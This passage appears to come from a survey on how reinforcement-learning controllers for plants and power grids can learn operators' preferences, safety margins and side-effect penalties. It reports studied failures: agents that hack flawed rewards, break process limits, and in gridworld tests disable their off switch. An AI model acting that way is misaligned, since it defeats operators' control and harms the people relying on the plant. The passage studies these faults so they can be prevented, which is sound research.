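Someone who judges by regret considers how a segment affects later outcomes, as well as the reward collected in it. In the tank example from the previous section, overflow is certain once the level passes 70 with an inflow of 20. A recording that ends at a level of 80 shows no overflow and may have a high partial return. An experienced operator would still reject it, because the agent has let the level rise too far to prevent an overflow.

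A learner that assumes partial return must attribute this rejection to something in the recording. It may infer that operators dislike a level of 80 in itself. If engineers later fit a faster valve, that level may be safe, but the learned reward will still penalise it.

Ranking by regret also avoids penalising an agent for bad luck. Suppose one agent scores −10 in a storm, when no policy could have done better, and another scores 2 on a calm day when it could have scored 5. Partial return ranks the second agent higher, whereas regret ranks the first higher because it made no mistakes.

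The bioreactor expert may have judged segments partly by how production was likely to go afterwards. More biomass should speed up later production, though biomass is not itself the product. With 20-minute segments, the expert could see penicillin building up faster, and often preferred the segment with more biomass. The learned reward then increased with biomass itself, and two of the three best agents trained on it broke the biomass limit.

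This mistake does not always make the agent behave badly. Lin and Brown note that a partial-return model fitted to regret judgements roughly learns how each action compares with the best one available, and that maximising this leads to the same best policy. The risk is greater if designers interpret the learned reward as a list of what operators value, add it to a written reward, or reuse it on a plant that behaves differently.

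Asking operators to compare whole runs reduces the problem. If two runs start in the same state and continue to the end, $V^*(s_1)$ is the same for both and no further reward is available afterwards. When outcomes are certain, partial return and regret then rank the runs in the same order. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, use complete runs to limit such errors. They say it is unclear whether people judge whole runs by regret, though earlier evidence suggests that regret fits judgements of short segments better than partial return does. Complete runs are also impractical for some systems. For example, nobody can watch two month-long grid runs and compare them fairly.

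### Rare but severe harm

Comparisons reveal the order of outcomes better than the size of the differences between them. An operator who always prefers a small overload to a blackout has shown that a blackout is worse, but not how much worse. This matters when the agent must keep its average cost below a limit. Suppose the limit is 5, and nine runs out of ten have a true cost of 1 while the tenth has a cost of 100. The true average is 10.9, which breaks the limit. If the learned cost of the tenth run is 3, the order is still right, but the average is 1.2 and the agent appears to meet the limit comfortably.

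Li, Ruan and Geng (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference*, found this kind of underestimate in simulated robots. Their method learns a cost from comparisons and from labels that mark each run as safe or unsafe. The standard version is trained to give unsafe runs a cost above zero. Li and colleagues add a "dead zone" that pushes this cost above a higher value, $\delta$, which raises the learned cost of severe failures.

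Agents exceeded the true limit on five of six tasks with the standard model but met it on all six with the dead zone. On the Button task, where the limit was 40, the dead zone reduced the average cost from 50.8 to 37.5 and the return only from 9.0 to 8.7. A small $\delta$ changed little in two tasks, and a large one made the agents overcautious. The method adjusts $\delta$ during training until the predicted share of unsafe runs matches the share labelled unsafe.

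The dead zone works like a safety margin against the learner's own errors. But Li and colleagues assume that feedback is consistent and free of noise, so their results do not show how well the method would work with real operators' answers.

### Operators with different goals

Some operators in a control room may care most about cost and others about avoiding unnecessary switching, even if all of them refuse to risk a blackout. Lin and Brown tried to separate the preferences that such a group shares from those that vary between its members. They used six simulated robot tasks, with invented users who had different goals but the same safety rules. A program generated the users' answers from known rewards.

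The simplest approach learns one reward from everyone's comparisons and adds it to the reward for a new task. Lin and Brown prove that, with unlimited data, the learned reward will rank every safe run above every unsafe one if the penalty for an unsafe step is large enough. In their notation the penalty $K$ must satisfy

$$K > 2L \max |r_{\text{user}}|$$

where $L$ is the number of steps and $r_{\text{user}}$ is the part of the reward that differs between users. If that part stays between −1 and 1 and a run has 50 steps, the penalty must be more than 100. A blackout might meet this condition. A preference for 15 MW of margin over 10 probably would not, because most operators would give up some margin for a large enough benefit.

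A single learned reward also takes on the goals of whoever answers most of the questions. Lin and Brown instead learn a set of *skills*, each reflecting the preferences of one kind of user. A second policy then combines the skills to earn the reward for a new task. Since every user avoids unsafe behaviour, the skills should avoid it too.

| Method | Task reward (1 = agent that knows the safety rule) | Safety cost (1 = agent trained on task reward alone) |
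|---|---:|---:|
| Task reward alone | 1.46 | 1.00 |
| Task reward plus one learned reward, equal weights | 0.82 | 0.05 |
| Combined skills, two versions | 0.92–0.93 | 0.02–0.03 |

When one type of user supplied ten times as much data as the others, the skill-based agents barely changed, but the agents with a single learned reward got clearly worse. Randomly reversing some of the answers made the skill-based agents less safe. These agents rely on skills that users already prefer, which could please operators who value familiar behaviour but might also rule out a remedy that none of them has seen.

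### Correcting an existing agent

Operators who already have a capable agent may want to change only some of its behaviour. *PREFINE* (Verma, Kulur and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned policies that had learned to earn high rewards regardless of safety. It used 100 safe runs and 20 unsafe ones for each of 12 simulated tasks. The benchmark's cost function labelled the runs safe or unsafe, in place of human judgement.

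At each state in a recorded run, training compares the recorded action with one that the agent would choose now. It makes the recorded action relatively more likely if the run was safe and less likely if it was unsafe. Some of these comparisons are wrong, because the agent's own action may be just as safe as the recorded one. The training objective therefore has an extra term for imitating the safe runs. In tests without this term, the agent became safer but quickly lost much of its ability to do the task.

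All 12 original policies broke the safety limit, and the fine-tuned ones met it on 11 tasks. How much performance the agents kept varied a lot between tasks, although Verma and colleagues say they kept their original performance. A simulated ant kept all of its reward (a score of 0.93), while an agent's score in the BallRun task fell from 0.95 to 0.41. An operator might accept a loss of that size in exchange for safety, but should be told about it first.

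Starting from an existing policy may also help keep an agent's behaviour familiar to operators, provided that they are already used to the agent. *CHOP* (2026), which uses human preferences to improve how robots avoid obstacles, penalises one version of its policy for departing from the original. A similar penalty could be applied to an agent in a control room.

### Repairing a written reward

Comparisons can also correct the reward itself. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues keep the designer's formula and learn a correction $g$:

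$$\hat r(s, a, s') = r_{\text{written}}(s, a, s') + g(s, a, s')$$

Here $s'$ is the state that follows the action. In each round, the method trains an agent on the current reward and collects comparisons between the agent's runs and those of a reference policy, which could be the plant's existing controller. If the written reward already ranks two runs correctly, training keeps the correction for them close to zero. Otherwise, it mainly lowers the reward for the rejected run instead of raising the reward for the preferred one. This suits the common case in which the written reward is too high for unwanted behaviour.

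Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested the method on four simulated problems with faulty rewards. In one, the reward for managing a pandemic omitted the political cost of lockdowns, so the agent kept strict rules even when infections were low. A program answered the comparisons using the true reward. After two rounds of repair, the agents did better than those from every alternative method on three problems and matched those from one alternative on the fourth. They eventually outperformed the reference policy on all four.

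At the ETA factory, an operator could have compared the learning agent's runs with the rule-based controller's and rejected runs that kept the storage tank constantly active. A correction learned from these choices would leave the gas and electricity prices in the reward readable. The correction itself is a neural network, which is much harder to inspect, although other researchers have learned rewards in more readable forms. The corrected reward may also still have flaws that the agent can exploit. In a simulated diabetes treatment, training longer on a corrected reward eventually made the agent worse.

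### Demonstrations, logs and hidden constraints

Operators can provide evidence of their preferences without answering questions. *Inverse reinforcement learning* uses their recorded behaviour. It assumes that the operator acts roughly optimally for some unknown reward, and searches for a reward under which the recorded actions make sense.

*Inverse constrained reinforcement learning* assumes the reward is known and looks for missing constraints. If operators repeatedly pass up a profitable action, a hidden rule may forbid it. A simple version assumes operators choose each permitted plan with probability proportional to $e^{\text{reward}}$. The table applies this to three invented grid plans.

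| Plan | Highest line loading | Reward | Probability with no hidden rule | Probability if loading must stay below 90% |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| A | 98% | 3 | 67% | 0% |
| B | 88% | 2 | 24% | 73% |
| C | 80% | 1 | 9% | 27% |

If operators choose plan B ten days in a row, those choices are more than 50,000 times as likely with the hidden rule as without it. The method would therefore infer a safety margin of ten percentage points that nobody had written down.

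But this inference depends on the reward being right. Lin and Brown point out that such methods need access to the task reward behind the demonstrations. If plan A wears out a circuit breaker and the reward omits that wear, the method may wrongly infer a rule about line loading. Demonstrations are also expensive to collect, which is one reason Li and colleagues learn constraints from comparisons instead.

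### Learning from overrides

An override is a cheaper signal, because operators produce it as part of their work. Gaikwad and Doke (2025), in *NPO*, propose learning from overrides in data-centre networks, where engineers decide whether to take a faulty component out of service or leave it running. Their system gives each situation a score $R$ between 0 and 1 and recommends an action if the score is above a threshold. After the engineer responds, it updates the score:

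$$R \leftarrow R + \eta\,(y - R)$$

The target $y$ is 1 if the engineer approves and 0 if the engineer overrides the recommendation, and $\eta$ controls how fast the system learns. With $\eta = 0.2$, for example, one override lowers a score of 0.80 to 0.64. If the threshold is 0.7, the system will stop recommending that action in that situation. The system also adjusts the threshold to get more approvals and fewer overrides. A separate set of safety rules, which learning can't change, screens every recommendation.

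Overrides can reveal preferences that the official rules leave out. Gaikwad and Doke give the example of a policy that allows engineers to remove a link below a certain bandwidth. If the engineers consistently refuse to do so at off-peak times, the system can learn this practice while the policy stays the same.

Gaikwad and Doke say that large data centres use the system, but they present the work as a proof of concept. Their experiments use simulated operators. Disagreement with these operators fell when the system learned from overrides. Choosing thresholds to increase reward did not ensure that disagreement fell, so a rising reward was a poor sign that the system was doing what the operators wanted.

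An override shows that an operator rejected an action, but not what the operator wanted instead. Acceptance is even harder to interpret, because a busy engineer may accept a recommendation without checking it, and the system can count that as approval. Once the system stops recommending an action, engineers have fewer chances to approve it, so a mistaken override may be slow to correct.

### Margins and missing emergencies

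Safety margins are hard to learn from operators' logs, because logs record what operators did but not why. In the invented grid example, operators may have avoided plan A because of its high line loading, because it used an unfamiliar switching state, or because a component it needed was out for maintenance. Each reason would lead to a different choice on another day. An agent that learned "stay below 90%" would waste capacity if the real reason was maintenance. If the real reason was the unfamiliar switching state, the agent could still choose such a state at 85% loading.

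Recovery is harder still to learn from logs. Good operators rarely get into serious trouble, so their records contain few examples of how to get out of it. Verma and colleagues similarly note that unsafe data are hard to collect for driving. An agent can learn from years of grid data that operators stay near the reference topology, yet have almost no evidence of what they would do with five substations split and a storm approaching.

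Supporters reasonably reply that designers can show people simulated versions of the rare cases and ask them for reasons. In *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models*, Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues (2026) do both with a method called DROPJ, which they tested with real people on a car-racing game. They first trained a simulator on 600 recorded drives. A person then drove in the simulator for about five minutes, sometimes leaving the road on purpose, which produced dangerous situations without risking a real car.

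A person then judged 500 pairs of short clips taken from those simulated drives, first answering whether each clip was safe. If only one was safe, DROPJ recorded the strongest possible preference for it. If both were safe, the person chose the better one and DROPJ recorded a weaker preference. If both were unsafe, it recorded a tie. The extra safety questions added less than a second to the average time for each pair, and judging all 500 pairs took about 66 minutes.

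In ten test drives, the DROPJ agent spent significantly less time off the road than agents trained on comparisons alone. It also earned a lower return, because it slowed down for bends. The method still worked with many wrong answers about which safe clip was better, but it failed when more than 15% of the answers about unsafe clips were wrong.

Kazantzidis and colleagues also tested a harder version of the game with potholes and other cars, in which the person gave the most serious reason for rejecting a clip. The person rejected clips in which the car was heading for an obstacle, even if it had not yet hit anything. When the designers gave avoiding obstacles slightly more weight than staying off the grass, the car kept a safe distance from potholes and other cars, sometimes by driving on the grass. This is good evidence that an agent can learn from people's judgements to keep a safe distance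 that nobody has specified as a number.

The size of that margin depends on the person. A second person judged the same clips and disagreed with the first on about 2% of the pairs that involved danger, but the agent trained on the second person's answers went close to the edge of the road slightly more often, probably because that person counted more borderline cases as safe. Experienced grid operators could easily differ by more than these two people did.

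To simulate rare cases, a learned simulator needs some examples of failure, so Kazantzidis and colleagues recommend including past failures or controlled unsafe runs in its training data. This is a serious problem for a plant that has only logs of normal operation. Grid companies, however, can simulate outages from known physics and show operators emergencies that have never happened.

Even with good simulations, the questions must let operators express what they know about recovery. DROPJ and the bioreactor study both recorded a tie when both segments were unsafe, so a car that left the road and returned immediately would get no more credit than one that stayed on the grass. An operator would care a great deal about that difference. Designers could fix this by also asking which of two agents handled a bad situation better.

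## The case for agents that treat their reward as incomplete

An agent can learn from comparisons, logs and overrides only about situations that operators have met or that someone has thought to show them. Some researchers conclude that no method will ever produce a complete list of operators' preferences, so an agent should always assume that its reward is incomplete.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives a theoretical argument for treating reward as incomplete. It proves that, under certain conditions, making a fixed objective about outcomes safe for a sufficiently capable agent would take a prohibitive amount of information. One of its examples is a coding agent that maintains an energy grid's software. Random actions would probably do little harm, because an agent needs some skill even to get a code change accepted. The danger comes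 from an agent skilled enough to find extreme ways of raising its score. The paper also shows that limiting the agent's capabilities by the right amount avoids catastrophe and still produces valuable results. Today's plant controllers are far weaker than the agents in these proofs, so the argument supports restraint in general but doesn't establish how much a cooling plant's controller needs.

### The written reward as evidence

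In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues treat the written reward as evidence about what the designer wants, interpreted in light of the situations the designer had in mind. Their agent infers which preferences could have led someone to write that reward.

Let $\phi(\xi)$ be a list of the features of a run $\xi$, such as its cost and its overloads, and let $w$ be the true weights on those features. The designer writes the weights $\tilde w$ while thinking of a training environment $\tilde M$. An agent that follows the written reward there produces runs with average features $\tilde\phi$. The probability that $w$ are the true weights is then

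$$P(w \mid \tilde w, \tilde M) \propto \frac{e^{\beta\, w \cdot \tilde\phi}}{\tilde Z(w)}\, P(w)$$

$P(w)$ is the probability of $w$ before seeing the reward, and $\beta$ reflects how good the designer is at writing rewards. $\tilde Z(w)$ sums the same exponential over every reward the designer could have written. Dividing by it means $w$ gains support only if the chosen reward does better under $w$ than the alternatives would have. If two sets of weights score all behaviour in training identically, the written reward gives no reason to prefer either.

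Suppose no training scenario for a grid agent contained a line out for maintenance. Let the feature $z$ be 1 if a plan changes switches in a substation with a line out, and 0 otherwise. In training, $z$ was always 0, so its weight did not affect the reward in any run. The designer in effect gave it a weight of 0, but −10 or +10 would have fit the training runs equally well.

Then a line goes out of service for maintenance. Plan A saves €8,000 but changes switches in the affected substation, while plan B saves €5,000 and leaves that substation alone. Each €1,000 saved is worth one point.

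| Weight on $z$ | Plan A | Plan B |
|---|---:|---:|
| −10 | −2 | 5 |
| 0, as written | 8 | 5 |
| +10 | 18 | 5 |
| Average of the three | 8 | 5 |
| Worst of the three | −2 | 5 |

An agent that takes the reward literally chooses plan A. So does one that averages over the possibilities, so uncertainty does not make an agent cautious by itself. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore have the agent plan for the worst case over a sample $W$ of plausible weights:

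$$\xi^* = \arg\max_{\xi}\, \min_{w \in W}\, w \cdot \phi(\xi)$$

This agent chooses plan B without information about why an operator might dislike plan A. A crew might be working in the substation, or the missing line might leave fewer ways to recover from a fault.

The worst-case rule needs a reference point. Suppose the designer had instead coded the same feature as 1 for plans that leave the substation alone and 0 for plans that switch there. With the same three weights, plan A would always score 8 and plan B could score as low as −5, so the agent would choose plan A. Measuring each plan against the average features seen in training prevents this, because plan B then matches the training data and plan A departs from it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared three reference points and found this one worked best, though they expect the right choice to depend on the situation.

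"Inverse Reward Design" tested its method in a gridworld, a small simulated map that an agent crosses one square at a time. The training map contained only dirt, grass and a target, but 5% of the test map was lava. Agents that took the reward literally ran into lava much more often than agents that used the method. The method helped even when the agent had no lava detector and received only 50 raw sensor values. It did less well when the reward relied on a classifier that sorted all terrain into the known types, because it was harder to infer the plausible rewards from terrain that had already been sorted. An agent that sees a plant's faults only through a detector for three known kinds of fault could have the same problem.

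### Errors in the training scenarios

Inverse reward design assumes that the written reward leads to roughly the right behaviour in training. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, object that it therefore does not prevent side effects caused by a reward that was already wrong during training. At the ETA factory, the agent kept the storage tank permanently active in both the simulator and the real plant, so inverse reward design would have treated this behaviour as intended. It is also optimistic to assume that designers will write a reward that works in training. When Booth and colleagues set designers a simple feeding task, more than half wrote a faulty reward.

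One remedy is to collect more evidence of the designer's preferences. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) lets the designer write a separate reward for each environment and treats each one as an observation of the same underlying preferences. A grid engineer could write one reward for storms, another for quiet nights and a third for maintenance periods, instead of a single formula that works for all of them. *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes *Assisted Robust Reward Design* as a method in which the learner searches for an unusual environment where the reward fails, so that the designer can revise the reward.

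Questions would also help because a worst-case planner avoids anything new, including things its operator would like. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a giant pot of gold, and expect that handling it will require follow-up questions to the designer.

### Penalties for lost options

Instead of working out what the designer meant, an agent can simply try not to close off future possibilities. This would protect many recovery paths that nobody had specified. Krakovna and colleagues, at DeepMind, subtract a penalty from the reward at each step:

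$$r(s_t, a_t) - \beta\, d(s_{t+1};\, s'_{t+1})$$

Here $s'$ is a *baseline* state, such as the one the system would be in if the agent had done nothing, $d$ measures how much worse the actual state is, and $\beta$ now sets the size of the penalty. Their measure uses the *reachability* of state $y$ from state $x$:

$$R(x; y) = \max_{\pi} E\left[\gamma^{N_\pi(x;\,y)}\right]$$

where $N_\pi(x; y)$ is the number of steps that policy $\pi$ takes to get from $x$ to $y$. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a grid that needs one step to return to the reference topology has a reachability of 0.9 for that state. One that needs five steps has 0.59, and one that can never return has 0. *Relative reachability* averages the losses over all states:

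$$d_{RR}(s; s') = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{y \in S} \max\big(R(s'; y) - R(s; y),\, 0\big)$$

Earlier measures depended only on whether the agent could return to one baseline state. They gave the maximum penalty for any irreversible action, so an agent that broke a hundred vases received the same penalty as one that broke a single vase.

The average weights all states equally, which is a drawback for operators. A grid with 30 couplers has more than a billion switching states, and the reference topology would count as one of them. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving some states more weight, perhaps based on human feedback. They also say that the exact calculation, which compares every pair of states, is impractical for anything more complex than a gridworld.

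Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, replace reachable states with achievable goals. The designer supplies a set of auxiliary reward functions $R_1, \dots, R_n$, which can be random. $Q_i(s, a)$ is the return the agent could get on $R_i$ if it took action $a$ now and then pursued $R_i$ as well as possible. The agent's reward becomes

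$$R_{\text{AUP}}(s, a) = R(s, a) - \lambda\, \frac{\sum_i |Q_i(s, a) - Q_i(s, \varnothing)|}{\sum_i Q_i(s, \varnothing)}$$

where $\varnothing$ means doing nothing. Suppose an agent has two auxiliary goals, worth 10 and 6 if it does nothing. Opening a coupler changes these to 9 and 7, and an action that damages a transformer reduces them to 4 and 1. With $\lambda = 0.67$, the default in the experiments, the penalty is 0.08 for the coupler and 0.46 for the transformer. If each action earns 0.3 points on the main task, only opening the coupler is worthwhile.

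Random goals work because some kinds of damage make almost any goal harder to achieve. Turner and colleagues usually used 30 random reward functions but found that five were enough. They compared several agents on five gridworld tests.

| Behaviour to avoid | No penalty | Relative reachability, original version | Attainable utility preservation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing a crate into a corner | Fails | Passes | Passes |
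| Bumping into a person | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| Disabling an off switch | Fails | Fails | Passes |
| Saving a vase, then letting it break | Passes | Fails | Passes |
| Stopping a pallet on its way to a person | Passes | Passes | Passes |

The agent in the last column had a perfect model of its world, but a version that learned without a model still disabled the off switch. Turner and colleagues think relative reachability would also pass all five tests if it used the same baseline and penalised gains as well as losses.

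Neither penalty does much to keep the agent's behavior familiar to operators. An agent that constantly charges and discharges a storage tank can stop at any time, so it loses few options, however strange the pattern looks to operators. Both penalties also depend on what the agent could still do, which an ordinary reward function may not be able to express.

### The choice of baseline

Critics point out that these penalties depend heavily on the baseline. If the baseline is the starting state, the agent has a reason to undo changes made by others. In one of Krakovna and colleagues' tests, the agent took a sushi dish off a conveyor belt before a customer could eat it. A power-grid agent with this baseline might close a coupler that an operator had opened for maintenance.

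Comparing the outcome with what would have happened if the agent had never acted causes a different problem. An agent rewarded for taking a vase off a conveyor belt then has a reason to put it back, because the vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing. On a power grid, an agent might for the same reason save a line from tripping and later let it trip.

The usual solution is to compare the effects of each action with what would happen if the agent did nothing at that step. Penalties with this baseline avoided both faults in the experiments. The agent also has to look several steps ahead to catch delayed effects, such as those of disabling an off switch. But the baseline fails where doing nothing is disastrous. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a car on a winding road, which will crash if the agent driving it does nothing. The agent then gets no penalty for spilling coffee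 in the car, because a crash would have spilled it anyway.

Operators also sometimes need an agent to do something drastic. A grid agent, for example, may have to cut off some customers to keep the rest supplied. Krakovna and colleagues reply that a large enough task reward will outweigh the penalty, so an agent will break eggs to make an omelette but still walk round a vase. This works only if the penalty's weight, $\beta$, is set correctly. In their experiments, they tried eight values for each test and kept the one that scored best on the designer's true preferences, but nobody can calculate that score for a real plant.

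Turner and colleagues suggest starting with a strong penalty and reducing it until the agent does useful work. This is sensible for routine operation, but it would not show whether the penalty would still keep the agent from taking an action that the plant needs once in ten years.

### Preferences in the state of the plant

A penalty for lost options doesn't distinguish wanted changes from unwanted ones. Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019) observe in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* that an agent usually starts work in a place that people have already arranged to suit themselves. If a fragile vase stands intact in a busy room, its owner has probably been careful to walk round it.

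Their method considers everything a person might have done before the agent arrived. If $\theta$ are the weights of the person's reward and $s_0$ is the state the agent finds, then

$$p(s_0 \mid \theta) = \sum_{\tau \text{ ending in } s_0} p(\tau \mid \theta)$$

where each $\tau$ is a possible history of states and actions. The method finds the weights that make $s_0$ most likely and adds the resulting reward to the written one. For example, a grid does not close its own couplers after a storm. An agent that found almost all of them closed, after years of faults and repairs, could infer that operators keep returning to the reference topology.

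The method also learned which changes people wanted. In one gridworld, a toy train would stop unless someone gave it a new battery, but the written reward covered only reaching a door. Agents trained with relative reachability or another impact penalty counted the use of a battery as a side effect and let the train stop. Shah and colleagues' agent saw that one battery was gone and the train was still running, so it delivered the next battery.

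When the person would never have gone near the vase, the agent could learn nothing about their preferences from finding it intact, and walked through it. Emergency equipment that operators have had no reason to touch could mislead an agent in the same way. When the agent did not know where the person had started, it considered more possible histories and avoided the vase. All these tests assumed that the agent knew exactly how its world worked and which features might matter, which Shah and colleagues call unrealistic.

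### Assistance games and updated objectives

In assistance games, which Hadfield-Menell, Russell and others introduced in 2016 as "cooperative inverse reinforcement learning", the operator and the agent both want to maximise the same reward, but only the operator knows what it is. Learning about the reward is therefore part of the agent's task. The agent may do best by watching, asking a question or waiting, and the operator has a reason to act in ways that teach the agent. An agent that is unsure of the reward can also have a reason to let the operator switch it off, because the operator's decision is evidence that the agent's plan was bad. Turner and colleagues, citing a 2018 analysis by Ryan Carey, point out that the approach assumes the agent correctly models the form human rewards can take. For example, if none of the rewards the agent considers includes familiarity, the operator's overrides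 can't teach it that familiarity matters.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell analysed both caution and regular contact with a person, using the model in which omitted attributes fall to their minimum. Suppose the agent keeps every omitted attribute at its starting value, $s_K^{(0)}$, and the designer gives it the proxy

$$\tilde U(s_J) = U\big(s_J,\, s_K^{(0)}\big)$$

where $s_J$ are the attributes the proxy includes. The proxy then equals the true value in every state the agent can reach, so any gain is real. But there may be no gain to make. In the earlier example of a plant with $x^2 + m^2 \le 100$, an agent that had to keep the safety margin $m$ at its initial 10 could save nothing. The true value would stay at 10, although the best possible is about 14.1.

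Updating the objective can give a better result. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell first show that if the agent might waste resources, switching it off immediately gives the best guaranteed result. They then assume an efficient agent, which reduces an omitted attribute only as far as it must to improve the proxy. At each review, a person gives it a proxy containing the attributes with the highest sensitivity, meaning the most value per unit of resource. For the plant, the sensitivities are $1/(2x)$ for savings and $1/(2m)$ for margin. At $x = 6$ and $m = 8$, these are 0.083 and 0.063, so the proxy should contain savings. When $x$ and $m$ are both 7.1, the sensitivities are equal and the person should stop the agent, which is then at the best point.

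With more attributes, this guarantee can stop holding before the agent reaches the best point. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that combining the two ideas solves this problem in their model. At each review, the proxy contains the most and least sensitive attributes, and the agent keeps all the others fixed. The state then converges to the best possible one, provided that each further unit of an attribute adds no more benefit than the last and uses no fewer resources.

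However, at each review someone still has to know which attributes matter most. Operators may find this easier than writing a complete list in advance, since they can look at the plant and say the margin has become too thin. The reward repairs by Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues are a practical counterpart to these reviews. Their method also outperformed other repair methods on a gridworld reward that wrongly penalised some good actions, so feedback may correct excessive caution too.

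### Tests beyond gridworlds

Most experiments on these ideas use gridworlds. They show clearly which design choices cause which faults, but give little evidence of how well the methods would work on a plant with thousands of interacting parts. In 2019, *SafeLife 1.0* introduced larger worlds based on Conway's Game of Life, in which patterns of cells grow and die, and noted that the penalties needed more research before they could handle such settings. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) then applied attainable utility preservation to four SafeLife tasks in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*. A single random auxiliary goal was enough for the agent to complete its tasks and avoid many side effects.

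A more recent method comes closer to real control problems. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, start from a reference policy, which could be a plant's existing controller. They assume that the written and true rewards have a correlation of $\rho$ in the situations this policy encounters, and train the agent for the worst true reward that fits. With the rewards on a standard scale, the improvement over the reference policy is at least

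$$\rho\, G - \sqrt{1 - \rho^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2 - G^2}$$

where $G$ is the agent's average written reward and $\chi^2$ measures how far its behaviour departs from the reference policy. The guarantee holds only if the agent never does anything the reference policy would never do.

With a correlation of 0.9, an agent that scores $G = 1$ with a departure of 2 will improve the true reward by at least 0.46. An agent that scores higher, at 1.5, but with a departure of 12 has a lower bound of about −0.01, so it might do worse than the controller it replaces. This bound would suit operators who value familiar behaviour, but it also discourages remedies that the old controller never tried.

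Liu and colleagues tested the method in five simulated environments, including traffic control, pandemic response and blood glucose management. It achieved better worst-case rewards than an earlier method that also penalised departures from a reference policy, and its results varied less as the correlation changed. Some advantage in worst-case reward is unsurprising, because the method optimises for it. The steadier results are better evidence for operators, who rarely know how well a written reward matches what they want.

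Researchers also use caution about rewards when they train language models. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) trained a reward model to give lower scores where it might be overestimating. A language model could then maximise those scores without the usual penalty for moving away from its original behaviour, and still not exploit errors in the reward. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that several such methods are special cases or approximations of one formula:

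$$\tilde r = -\beta \log E\left[e^{-r/\beta}\right]$$

The cautious value approaches the worst case as $\beta$ gets very small and the average as $\beta$ gets very large. Plan A in the maintenance example could be worth −2, 8 or 18. With $\beta = 5$ its cautious value is 2.8, so the agent prefers plan B, which is worth 5. With $\beta = 50$ plan A's cautious value is 7.3, so the agent chooses plan A. Designers can therefore adjust how cautious an agent is, but they still need a reason for the level they choose.

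### Emergencies

Caution can be dangerous when a system is already failing. Suppose a grid will collapse unless the agent disconnects some customers in the next step. Its two auxiliary goals will be worth 2 and 1 if it does nothing, and 10 and 6 if it acts. Attainable utility preservation penalises any change from doing nothing, including an improvement, so with $\lambda = 0.67$ the agent loses 2.9 points for saving the grid. That is more than six times the penalty for damaging the transformer.

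Relative reachability penalises only losses of options, so it would not discourage a rescue that left every option at least as open as doing nothing would. But there is a good reason to penalise gains too, because an agent can also keep more options open by disabling its off switch. In the gridworld tests, some agents that were penalised only for losses did this. Operators need an agent that will act in an emergency and will also let them switch it off.

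A better baseline could help with both. Krakovna and colleagues suggest that a car could compare its actions with following the road instead of doing nothing, but they note that such a baseline is hard to define for every task. Defining one is easier for plant operators, who often already have a rule-based controller or an emergency procedure. If the procedure would disconnect the same customers as the agent but leave the off switch alone, the agent would receive almost no penalty for disconnecting them and still receive a large one for disabling the switch. This protection is weakest in an emergency that the procedure does not cover, where the agent may have to choose between an unfamiliar remedy and a default that makes things worse.

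## The case for leaving the choice to the operator

Most of the methods described so far determine how an agent will treat operators' preferences before it faces a given situation. Designers can instead leave the final decision to the operator. The software either finds good plans and shows how they differ, or runs the plant itself and alerts the operator when its uncertainty is high. The operator then weighs factors the reward function leaves out, such as a repair crew's schedule or doubts about tomorrow's wind forecast.

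Leaving the choice to operators suits cases where they can judge a trade-off but can't quantify it. Westerbeck and colleagues designed their grid tool to offer a range of switching plans because they found it difficult to assign explicit costs to all the risks of heavier switching. Leyli-abadi and colleagues describe a similar idea called evaluative AI, which gives the operator evidence for and against several options instead of a single recommendation that the operator can only accept or reject.

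### TenneT's four criteria

TenneT, which runs the Dutch high-voltage grid, checks each evening whether the next day's flows will be secure. A switching plan $s$ gives the topology $g_t$ for each hour $t$ of that day. Groeneveld and colleagues score plans on the four criteria TenneT uses, and a lower score is better on each:

$$\begin{aligned}
LF_1(s) &= \max_{t}\, LF_1(g_t, t) &&\text{worst N-1 loading}\\
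d(s) &= \max_{t}\, d(g_t) &&\text{topological depth}\\
w(s) &= \sum_{t=1}^{23} \mathbf{1}[g_t \ne g_{t-1}] &&\text{number of switches}\\
z(s) &= \sum_{t=0}^{23} \mathbf{1}[g_t \ne \tilde g] &&\text{hours away from the reference topology}
\end{aligned}$$

$LF_1(g_t, t)$ is the highest loading on any line in hour $t$ after the worst single outage, and $d(g_t)$ is the depth of that hour's topology. $\tilde g$ is the reference topology, and $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise.

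The safety margin is the distance between $LF_1$ and 100%. Depth and the number of switches measure how simple a plan is. Depth also indicates how much work returning to the reference topology would take, and $z$ indicates how much of the day the grid would spend away from it. But neither shows that returning is safe, because closing a coupler at the wrong moment can overload a line. The switch count is also crude because it counts the hours in which the topology changes, so rearranging three substations at once scores the same as changing one.

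Three invented plans show how the criteria work. Plan A splits one substation from 17:00 to 21:00 and otherwise keeps the reference topology. Plan B keeps two substations split all day. Plan C is like plan A but splits a different substation, from 15:00 to 21:00.

| Criterion | Plan A | Plan B | Plan C |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Worst N-1 loading | 97% | 86% | 98% |
| Topological depth | 1 | 2 | 1 |
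| Switches | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Hours away from the reference topology | 4 | 24 | 6 |

Plan A *dominates* plan C because it is at least as good on every criterion and better on two. Neither A nor B dominates the other, because A is shallower and spends 20 more hours in the reference topology, while B has 11 percentage points more margin and needs no switching during the day. (B's switching score of zero leaves out the switching needed before midnight to set it up.) The plans that no other plan dominates form the *Pareto front*, and a menu tool shows the operator some or all of them.

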